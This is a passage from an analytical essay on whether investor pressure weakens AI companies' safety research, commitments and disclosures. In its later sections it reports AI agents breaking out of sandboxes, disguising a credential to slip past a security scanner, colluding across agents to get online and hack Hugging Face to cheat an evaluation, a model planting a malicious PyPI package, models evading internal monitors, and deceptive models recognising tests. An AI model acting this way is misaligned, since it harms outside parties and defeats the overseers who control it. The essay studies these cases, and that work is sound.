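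Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argued in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) that Anthropic counted AI's potential harm to its shareholders but not to everyone else. He compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks he had assembled with Oxfam. He found that Anthropic mentioned people's overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentioned the loss of workers' skills.

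Some of his examples have little to do with Anthropic, such as Kenyan workers who labelled toxic material for OpenAI and a fraud algorithm that wrongly flagged people in the Netherlands. A company has no reason to use its prospectus to list harms it didn't cause. His general point is sounder. Risk factors are meant to warn investors about threats to the business, so a harm that never leads to a lawsuit, a regulation or a lost customer doesn't belong there, however many people it affects.

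Chakravorti proposed that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harm to outsiders. On the cover of the S-1, Anthropic acknowledges that as a public benefit corporation it has a duty to people "materially affected by our conduct". Delaware law already requires public benefit corporations to report periodically on how they have served those people. Chakravorti thinks Anthropic's reports so far describe its efforts rather than the results.

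He also noticed a risk factor in which Anthropic told investors that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation". If its lawyers take this risk seriously, they have a reason to soften future essays and system cards, and the public would then learn less from those documents.

### Other companies' filings

According to Ortutay, risk factors filled 38 of the more than 250 pages in the filing by SpaceX, xAI's parent, and 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's. That is about 15% of SpaceX's filing and 28% of Anthropic's, even though SpaceX also had to cover the dangers of launching rockets. Elon Musk has warned about AI for longer than Anthropic has existed, so a founder's worries don't determine how much a company writes about risk. Page counts don't show whether SpaceX described the dangers of AI more mildly or just more briefly.

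When OpenAI goes public, its S-1 will offer a closer comparison. Its lawyers will have Anthropic's wording to work from, and if they copy it, the filing will reveal more about what lawyers consider legally safe than about what OpenAI's leaders fear.

Companies that were already public have mostly described AI as an ordinary business problem. Google's parent, Alphabet, warned in its annual report for 2018 that AI could raise "ethical, technological, legal, and other challenges" that might hurt its brands and demand for its products.

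Such warnings have since become routine. In the first large study of them, Lucas Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues (2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 American companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI risks rose from about 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. Companies wrote most often about legal trouble and competition, though a growing number mentioned wider dangers such as cyberattacks and fraud. Many of the warnings were generic or gave few details about what the company was doing in response. Anthropic's warnings are unusually specific by comparison, at least about things that have already gone wrong.

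### What private investors hear

Anthropic's S-1 is imperfect evidence of venture capital's influence, because the company's lawyers wrote it for public shareholders, under rules that don't apply to a venture capital pitch. Private investors had also seen Anthropic's growth and projections long before the public did, according to The Information's *What Anthropic's IPO Investors Want to Know*. It is mostly unknown whether the company also spoke to them more frankly about danger.

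In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on the pitch deck for Anthropic's Series C, a round that Spark Capital led the next month. In the deck, Anthropic told investors that it planned to build a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available, and that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy. It predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

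This is what a fund that depends on one enormous winner would want to hear. It is also in tension with the "race to the top", Amodei's name for getting AI companies to compete on safety. In his November essay, he wrote that the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he also wrote that the approach works better for the leading company, so Anthropic could have wanted the lead for both commercial and safety reasons. TechCrunch reported only parts of the deck, and other slides may have discussed danger.

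Before its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI advised its private investors to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could know what role money would play once AI surpassed people. Investors still put in billions. But the warning was about their returns, so they could have accepted it without considering whether the technology might hurt someone else.

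## Which safety work gets funded and which commitments last

If investors' habits affect safety at AI companies, they probably affect budgets and promises as well as prospectuses. Companies would probably spend the most on safety work that improves a product or produces a result they can show to outsiders, and would weaken costly promises as they raise more money, because each new group of investors pays a price that assumes more growth.

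Competition could produce the same behaviour without investors' influence, so confirming these predictions would prove little, though refuting them would be more informative.

### Safety work with and without customers

Some safety work is also product development. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they liked. Researchers developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots more helpful, which customers will pay for.

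Blocking misuse, for example by getting a model to refuse requests for a bomb recipe, keeps a company out of court and out of the news. Security protects the company's property, since a thief who copied a model could run it without paying to train it. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, has fewer immediate uses, though it might one day help a bank explain to a regulator why a model refused a loan. The hardest work to sell is research on dangers that no current customer faces, such as a model that behaves well in tests so that it can behave differently later.

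*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) categorizes 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The table groups the paper's eleven categories by commercial use and omits security, which the paper didn't cover.

| Kind of work | Categories included | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following instructions | Better use of human feedback | 31 | 39% |
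| Blocking misuse and failures | Robustness, tests for dangerous abilities, removing dangerous knowledge | 21 | 26% |
| Interpretability | Interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Dangers no current customer faces | Power-seeking, honesty, safety by design, deliberately misaligned test models, groups of AIs, control of untrusted AIs | 9 | 11% |

The top and bottom rows fit the prediction, but interpretability doesn't fit it well. It made up almost a quarter of the papers, although few customers could use the results. The top row also includes some research with little present value to customers, such as "debate", in which two AI systems argue and a person judges between them.

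Papers are a poor measure of effort, however. Delaney and colleagues point out that interpretability research is fairly harmless to publish, while some research on resisting attacks could help attackers. Companies therefore have a reason to publish less of the latter, and interpretability's share of the work may be smaller than the table suggests. Interpretability may also have more commercial value than it seems. Under the heading "Safety leads to sales", Fortune connected Anthropic's research on alignment and interpretability to its business customers' worries.

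Because so much work stays unpublished, Delaney and colleagues also asked what companies stood to gain from each category of research in reputation, regulatory compliance and usefulness. They identified three categories that companies were neglecting and probably wouldn't have much more incentive to pursue later: deliberately misaligned test models, safety among groups of AIs, and safety by design, which includes attempts to prove mathematically that a system will behave safely. They suggested that these might progress slowly unless governments, donors or universities funded them.

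That forecast was too pessimistic about at least one of the three. In March 2025 Anthropic published a study in which it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had teams of researchers try to discover it. OpenAI now lists "safety oversight & control" and "anti-scheming" among its research areas, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Founders' and employees' own concerns could explain this work, and Delaney and colleagues deliberately left such values out of their analysis. But the work has also become more commercially valuable, because customers now give models long tasks without watching every step. A model that lies about what it has done, which was only a thought experiment for most customers in 2022, is now a defect in the product.

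### What companies study less

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with research from six American universities. Of 9,439 papers on generative AI, 1,178, or about one in eight, were on safety and reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias.

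The researchers also found large gaps in work on healthcare, finance, misinformation, hallucinations (facts a model invents), copyright, and features that persuade or addict users. Some of these gaps are easy to explain commercially. A company that proved its chatbot was addictive would create evidence for anyone who wanted to sue it, and fixing the problem might mean people used the product less.

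The scarcity of published research on hallucinations is harder to explain. Business customers pay for reliability, so even a company that funded only profitable safety work would be expected to study hallucinations a great deal. Companies may be doing this research and keeping the results from their rivals. If so, published papers are an especially poor guide to the safety work that companies value most.

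Safety research across the field has also shifted. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that research on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to about 33% in 2025, while work on robustness, defence, limiting what models can do and mapping threats rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason, fell from about 18% to under 1%.

*Whose Safety?* links this change to the spread of chat models. Once millions of people were using chatbots, and some were trying to trick them, researchers had good reasons to study defences, whatever investors wanted. The change also seems to fit what investors would want, since a company with a product can use defences but has little use for theory. But the figures cover the whole field, not particular companies, so they don't show whether investors influenced it.

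### Few figures on staff, computing or money

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against a race to build superintelligence, asked AI companies roughly how many of their technical staff worked on safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Of the five companies that returned the survey, only China's Z.ai gave a number, "10+". The institute also couldn't assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it.

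Journalists have tried to count safety staff from outside. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) called investment in safety roles a "rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful models. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of the safety staff worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

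The share depends heavily on who counts as safety staff. If another 400 engineers spent most of their time training models to refuse dangerous requests, counting them would double it to 7%. But xAI's figure is so low that no reasonable definition would make it large.

Safety's share of staff can also fall while safety teams grow. If a company expands from 1,000 staff to 3,000 and its safety team grows from 50 to 90, the share drops from 5% to 3%. Something like this may be happening, because AI companies have been hiring so many salespeople. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales-related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's vacancies within about a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's.

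Computing power matters as much as staff, since many safety experiments require running or training large models. There is also little data on how much of it goes to safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a company that gives 50% of its computing to making models more capable, 45% to customers and an assumed 5% to safety. From one frontier company's accounts for 2026, Gan calculated that at least 73% of its spending on computing went to something other than paying customers, but that figure doesn't separate safety research from training the next model. Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves between uses.

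OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its controlling nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, had committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", including at least $1 billion by about March 2027. OpenAI hasn't said how much of this will go to safety research, and the foundation's grants don't show what the company itself spends.

### OpenAI's fifth

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team, led by the researchers Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. It made an unusually specific pledge to give this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Microsoft had agreed that January to a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion.

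OpenAI's promise to safety research covered a fifth of the computing it had obtained by mid-2023 and none that it bought afterwards, so the company could have kept the promise even as safety's share of its computing shrank. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing in mid-2023 and doubled its total every year, it would have 1,600 units by July 2027, and the 20 it had promised would be only about 1% of them.

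Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI had never given Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike's safety team the computing power it had promised. Both men left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his group had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups, and Sam Altman conceded that the company had a lot more to do on safety. Five months later, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion.

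This fits the prediction that costly promises weaken as financing grows. But Sutskever, the team's most senior supporter, had lost his influence because he voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, a reason that had little to do with fundraising. ChatGPT's popularity would also have made computing power scarce at OpenAI under any owner, because chips serving users were unavailable to researchers.

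The timing of such a promise can matter as much as its size. In Gan's model, safety research builds up knowledge that makes all later AI systems less dangerous, so computing used early does more good than the same amount used late. A company that waits until it is richer to catch up on safety would miss part of this benefit. It is also hard to verify that a company is keeping a fixed share for safety, because the same experiment may make a model both safer and more capable.

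### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined safety levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models, and said this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards weren't ready in time. The table lists the policy's main changes, as *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts them, alongside the money Anthropic was raising.

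| Date | Change to the policy | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | The first version implies a pause if safeguards fall behind | Valuation of $4 billion to $5 billion; Amazon agrees to invest up to $4 billion |
| October 2024 | Version 2.0 replaces some numerical thresholds with looser descriptions | Amazon adds $4 billion the next month |
| February 2026 | Version 3.0 drops the pause commitment | Anthropic raises $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation |
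| By June 2026 | Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Anthropic raises $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation |

Version 3.0 replaced the pause with regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and a set of safety goals that Anthropic called ambitious but nonbinding. It also turned some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

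Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". The policy argues that if a careful company pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections will lead. GovAI, an AI policy research institute, largely agreed. It noted that Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing safeguard, and thought that a promise nobody would keep was worse than an honest statement of the limits. But it warned that many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might now retreat from their own commitments too.

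*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* accepts that Kaplan may be right about the competition, but argues that Anthropic could no longer afford to stop because investors had paid for growth. PitchBook's valuation, for example, required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030.

Kaplan's reason would apply just as well to a laboratory funded by donations, if its leaders thought their rivals were reckless. The first version of the policy also let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them. Anthropic wrote that clause when it was worth less than 2% of its February 2026 valuation, so it was already worried about acting alone before its later investors put money in.

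### Why the dates prove little

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* observes that "every step happened at a higher valuation". But Anthropic's valuation had risen with every round since 2023, so any policy change, including a stricter one, would have come at a higher valuation than the previous change. Version 3.2, which gave the Trust more power, also came at a higher valuation than the version before it.

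It also means little that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in the same month as a funding round, because it closed a lettered round about every five months between March 2025 and May 2026. A policy change on a random day in that period would have had roughly a 40% chance of falling within a month of a round.

Anthropic's confrontation with the Pentagon also took place in February 2026, and a California law on safety frameworks had come into force in January. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company's lawyers might reasonably advise it to delete a promise it could be punished for breaking. A public finding that Anthropic had broken its safety promises would do more damage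 than the fine, which is trivial beside a $30 billion funding round. Going by the dates alone, one could blame the investors, the Pentagon or the state of California.

As with the warnings of catastrophe, better models could explain both the increased investment and the retreat from safety commitments. A company with weak models gives up little by promising to pause, because its models are far below the danger threshold. As the models improve, investors offer more for the company, and it gets closer to having to pause, which gives it more reason to drop the promise.

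### Slowing down without a promise

Both companies slowed down in 2026, even though they had loosened their promises to do so. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI described this second pause and said that stricter requirements, including written safety cases, were slowing its releases.

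In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Anthropic delayed training its next model soon after its IPO.

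These decisions are evidence that growing companies don't always stop being careful. OpenAI was preparing to go public and had good reason to want a new model on sale that October.

Investors might have approved of some of these decisions, though. Customers wouldn't want a model that deceives them and strays from its task, so OpenAI might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for commercial reasons alone. The September pause is harder to explain commercially because it concerned models that nobody outside the company was using, but OpenAI may have feared that another escape would bring lawsuits and new laws.

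The delays were also short. The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, and the first covered only part of OpenAI's training. The growth-pressure argument is that investors punish a company for falling behind its rivals, and a company can probably lose 25 days without falling far behind. A six-month pause over a danger that hadn't yet hurt anyone would be a much harder test, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has faced yet.

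It is hard to predict what a company will do from its promises. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* mentions a prediction market in which traders put the chance that Anthropic would ever pause under its policy at about a third when the policy was new, and at 2% by June 2026. OpenAI apparently never delivered computing power it had promised, but it later stopped training its best models under a framework that critics thought too weak to make it stop.

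### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require them to leave out some details. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

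Evaluators like these can find problems that customers and investors never see. Before the agreement, researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored the AI agents it used internally. METR reported in October that the agents could avoid the monitoring in several ways, and that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when the tests began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models.

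Anthropic let in outside evaluators a month before its IPO, when a bad report could have cost it billions of dollars. Because evaluators can publish embarrassing findings, that decision is a more convincing signal than a statement that the company takes safety seriously. A cynic could still say that they are the kind of safety measure an investor would choose, since they are easy to show to outsiders, cost very little compared with a training run, and can't stop a model's release.

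### Companies without venture investors

Google DeepMind and Meta are the best available comparison because neither depends on venture capital. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that both, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened their promises to pause. One of its reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

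The institute's seven outside reviewers gave each company grades, which the institute converted into scores from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

| Company | Source of money | Overall score | Safety framework | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Venture funds, cloud companies, later the public | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | Venture funds, Microsoft, SoftBank | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
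| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | Its own profits and public markets | 1.32 | C- | F |
| xAI | Venture funds, later SpaceX | 0.65 | D | F |
| Mistral | Venture funds | 0.33 | F | F |

The four companies that grew up on venture money average about 1.5 and the other two about 1.7, but there are too few companies for the difference to mean anything. The venture-backed companies differ far more among themselves, taking the top two places and the bottom two. If venture capital pushes companies towards carelessness, other influences, such as the founders' beliefs, can easily outweigh it.

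The institute isn't neutral, since its president, Max Tegmark, signed the statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its reviewers still ranked Anthropic first. They relied mostly on public documents and the companies' own answers, so a company that reports its work well may score higher than one that does good work but publishes little about it. Their evidence ended on June 3, before OpenAI's pauses.

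SaferAI, another nonprofit, graded only the written frameworks and also ranked Anthropic first. Its researchers, Stelling and colleagues, checked twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, the median company 18%, and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. A company that matched its best peer on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have improved a great deal by using existing practices.

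Some of the missing measures would have been inexpensive. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, though an auditor costs far less than a pause, and most had no senior executive in charge of risk. If companies dropped promises only to save money, they would likely keep inexpensive ones like these, so inexperience or indifference probably explains part of the problem. Companies may also prefer not to appoint someone whose job is to object.

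SaferAI's study also makes it less likely that the other companies simply copied Anthropic's retreat. In December 2025, two months before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, the study found that some commitments were already weakening without a clear explanation. Several companies were measuring their own risk against their competitors', and most had reserved the right to decide later whether to pause. OpenAI had rewritten its framework in April 2025 so it could relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without similar safeguards.

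Competition explains this pattern better than venture capital does. Google DeepMind and Meta don't need Anthropic's investors, but they face the same rivals and loosened the same promise. Regulation may have contributed, since all four companies had to prepare for American and European rules that refer to their frameworks. But Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the institute's findings to mean that voluntary commitments were weakening before governments had a lasting replacement, so regulators had not yet put much pressure on companies to keep them.

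Alphabet and Meta also have shareholders, so the comparison tests only whether venture investors have an effect beyond that of shareholders in general. If Google DeepMind had kept its pause commitment while Anthropic and OpenAI gave theirs up, venture capital would be a much more likely explanation.

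## Arguments from mechanism and arguments from track record

Before a company can hold back a dangerous model, it has to decide what counts as evidence of danger. A mechanistic argument is a prediction of what a system would do, based on how it works or how its developer trained it. A track-record argument is based on how systems have behaved so far.

People use both kinds of argument about the danger that a model might behave well only during tests. The mechanistic argument is that training rewards a model for behaviour its graders like, so a model that has picked up some other aim and can recognise a test can earn the full reward by behaving well only in tests. More training of the same kind then won't correct it.

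Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, answer this kind of worry by pointing to the track record of AI models. They argue that millions of people use these models every day, often in situations unlike anything in the training data, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. The three founded the startup Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

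Mechanistic arguments can be optimistic. Barnett and colleagues also argue that training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly, whereas evolution could shape people's brains only through their genes, so developers should get much closer to the motives they want. A track record can also be alarming, as OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2026.

Founders raise venture money partly by showing traction, which is a kind of track record. They might therefore come to demand a record of harm before they take a danger seriously. But there are also good reasons, unrelated to investors, to trust track records.

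### Learning from small releases

Theories about new technology often turn out to be wrong. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives an example from AI. Researchers long assumed, on theoretical grounds, that a neural network might get stuck while learning, at a setting that no small change could improve even though far better settings existed. Large networks mostly learn well anyway. But researchers did not expect adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that cause a model to make mistakes.

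Anthropic therefore chose to rely mainly on experiments, with some room for theory. It also argued that safety researchers need the most capable models because some dangers may not appear in weaker ones. That may be right, but it also justifies raising the money such models cost, so Anthropic had a financial reason to find the argument convincing as well.

Long theoretical arguments are also fragile. An argument with five steps, each 80% likely to be right given the earlier ones, is only 33% likely to be right as a whole. Nuño, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, distrusts such chains most when their concepts are vague, and he thinks many early arguments about AI danger were about systems quite unlike today's. He also suspects a selection effect, because a small group has spent years looking for arguments that AI is dangerous while people who find the idea absurd work on other things.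 He objected to near-certainty about catastrophe, but still put the chance at around 10%.

Small releases can reveal problems that developers did not find through theory or testing. Suppose a flaw appears in one conversation in 10,000. A developer that runs 1,000 tests before release has a 90% chance of missing it. If 1,000 of its staff then have 100 conversations each, the flaw will probably appear about ten times, before any customer has seen it.

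OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to imagine artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving in one leap, which is partly why it treated its early model GPT-2 with great caution and at first didn't release it. OpenAI now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. But it calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

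OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives perhaps the best example of this working. The company had given some staff access to a new model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models gave up when they met a barrier, but this one kept looking for a way round. OpenAI told it to post some results only on Slack, an office messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, and then posted the results publicly on GitHub. On another task, a security scanner blocked an access credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later.

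OpenAI's tests before this limited release hadn't caught such behaviour. OpenAI withdrew the model, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions instead of single steps. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks. OpenAI published this account on July 20, 2026, and disclosed a much more serious escape the next day.

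### What 1,000 clean tests can show

A clean record limits how often a model could be failing. If a model fails each test with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the failure rate at which a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time, so it solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*pn*), so *pn* is about ln 20, or roughly 3, and the bound is about 3/*n*.

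After 1,000 clean tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering that upper bound to one failure in a million would take about three million clean tests.

Whether a company releases a model can therefore depend on whether it must prove the model safe or others must prove it dangerous. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history in its statement on safety. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the statement tipped OpenAI towards releasing models unless it had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under such a rule, a company could release a model after 1,000 clean tests, but the same tests would not be enough if it had to show a failure rate below one in a million. OpenAI also wrote that the best time to act is before a risk fully materialises, so Brundage was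 describing a leaning rather than a stated rule.

The 3/*n* bound holds only if the tests are independent and future uses resemble them. Ten repeats of each of 100 scenarios may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, which would put the bound near 3%. The count of tests may have to restart for a new model, or for an old one with new tools.

A model that recognises tests breaks the second condition completely. In an invented example, a developer initially thinks there is a 90% chance that a model is safe, an 8% chance that it is openly unsafe and fails one test in 100, and a 2% chance that it is unsafe but recognises and passes every test.

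| The model is | Before testing | After 1,000 clean tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 90% | 97.8% |
| Openly unsafe | 8% | less than 0.001% |
| Unsafe, but passes every test | 2% | 2.2% |

The tests almost rule out the openly unsafe model and make the deceptive one slightly more likely. Another million tests of the same kind would make no difference. Whether the developer should have started with 2%, 20% or 0.002% depends on other evidence, such as research on how training affects a model's aims.

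Anthropic recognised this problem in 2023. It hoped to produce models that passed even very hard tests, but warned that passing them would be consistent with both a very optimistic scenario and one of the most pessimistic. It hoped interpretability research would help tell the two apart. If it did, researchers could check some mechanistic arguments by looking inside a model instead of waiting for it to fail.

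### Is there a second try?

The other main argument against relying on track records is that nobody may survive to learn from the worst failure. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Barnett and colleagues quote at length. Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers can test their ideas only on AI too weak to kill everyone, and that the same ideas must then work "on the first try" on AI that could.

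Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no sharp line between the two. They point out that Microsoft is hard to control or switch off but can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to go through a similar stage, when people can still see them go wrong and correct them. OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, which Barnett and colleagues attribute to the company releasing the models, seeing problems and fixing them.

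They also complain that no behaviour seems to count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, since a friendly model could always be pretending. A colleague who brings in homemade cookies could be planning to poison the office, they write, but nobody takes that seriously without specific evidence. The comparison is too favourable to AI, because people know much more about their colleagues' motives than about a model's. But the complaint is fair, and people who think good behaviour proves nothing should say in advance what they would expect to see from a weaker system if they were right.

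If AI becomes more powerful gradually, developers get more chances to learn only if weaker systems fail in ways that resemble the failures of stronger ones. Anthropic thought in 2023 that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful AI existed. Nuño expects dangers to appear first in milder forms. Both could be right about different dangers, because a weak model that tries to deceive people will often get caught, while a model that can't yet plan a deception will give no warning.

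Even people who agree about the uncertainty can disagree about what to do. OpenAI lists "embracing uncertainty" among its principles and takes it as a reason to learn by releasing models. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, argues instead that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, developers should wait until they know how to build it without causing extinction.

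### Where the comparison with staged financing fails

Iterative deployment works much like staged financing, which protects investors because they can stop after bad news and lose only what they have already put in.

Some AI failures fit this pattern well. The table gives a rough judgment of how five kinds compare.

| Failure | Would the developer notice in time? | Could it undo the harm? |
| --- | --- | --- |
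| An update makes a chatbot flatter its users | Probably, from complaints | Mostly, by restoring the old version |
| A model publishes a private result | Probably | No, if others have copied it |
| Thieves copy a model | Perhaps not | No |
| A model helps someone make a pathogen | Perhaps only after an outbreak | No |
| A model plants a weakness in its successor | Perhaps not | Only if someone finds it |

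OpenAI's GitHub mishap was a harmless example of the second kind. OpenAI quickly closed the post but notes that other people had already seen the model's method, and six later record-setting entries on the same benchmark cited it. If the discovery had been dangerous, closing the post would not have stopped it from spreading.

The test itself can also cause the damage. In the earlier example of staged financing, a $1 million test left the investors $8.1 million better off on average. If the test also carried a one in 1,000 chance of doing $10 billion of damage to outsiders, the average damage would be $10 million. That is more than the investors gain, but almost none of the damage would appear in their accounts.

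Investors can also end a test by withholding the startup's next payment, but a model that has reached the internet may keep working until someone notices. Iterative deployment therefore suits failures that are visible, limited and reversible, and it depends on someone watching closely enough to stop other kinds of failure.

### The break-ins of 2026

The escape OpenAI disclosed on July 21 happened during a test rather than a release. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that the models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation.

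OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how a test of its models' hacking ability went wrong. The test used 898 tasks, 198 of which the models had never solved. OpenAI meant each AI agent to work alone, without the internet. Starting during training in May, however, agents had left notes for one another in a system that stored software packages, and they used that system to get online. In July, agents stuck on the hardest tasks pooled their discoveries, searched other companies' systems for answers, and exploited previously unknown flaws to take over Hugging Face servers.

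Many of the agents had already obtained an answer by cheating, but they broke into a company because they believed the grader would also check their method. The grader didn't check it, so the break-in didn't improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part. One called the activity on the message board "clearly unethical".

Anthropic's four break-ins also happened during hacking exercises. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explained that the company had told the Claude models they had no internet access, but an error had left the connection open. Anthropic later found the fourth incident, which had happened in January and gone unnoticed for seven months.

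In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and Claude used credentials from one of them to reach a security company's database. Early in its reasoning, Claude had written that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

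In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. The testers had deliberately given it internet access this time, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

People who trust track records can find support in these events. The companies found the problems, and nobody has reported any deaths. The agents' main fault was reward hacking, which means getting a reward in a way the developer didn't intend. Researchers had seen it in a boat-racing game a decade earlier. This fits Barnett and colleagues' view that the most plausible dangers already have milder precedents. Ordinary precautions would also have helped. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

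People who prefer mechanistic arguments can point out that theorists had long predicted that AI systems pursuing almost any goal would seek access and resources. OpenAI observed that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and other things that might be useful to the group. The agents' failures also violated the independence assumption behind the 3/*n* bound, because one agent's discovery let many others fail in the same way.

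The events don't support every mechanistic warning equally, though. People usually worry that a model will behave well because it thinks it is being tested. Mythos 5 behaved badly while writing that its surroundings were a simulation. In both cases the model's conduct depends on whether it believes it is being tested, but anyone preparing only for the usual case might have missed what Mythos 5 did.

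The records of the break-ins did not have one obvious meaning either. In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had believed the targets were simulated. By September, the company had changed its mind and regretted relying so much on what Claude said it believed.

Researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger evidence that the internet was real, and the model mostly kept attacking until they made the evidence unambiguous. They also examined the model's internal activity, which weakly suggested that its statements didn't always match its internal state. Both methods test how the model arrives at its actions, so Anthropic needed mechanistic evidence to interpret its own track record.

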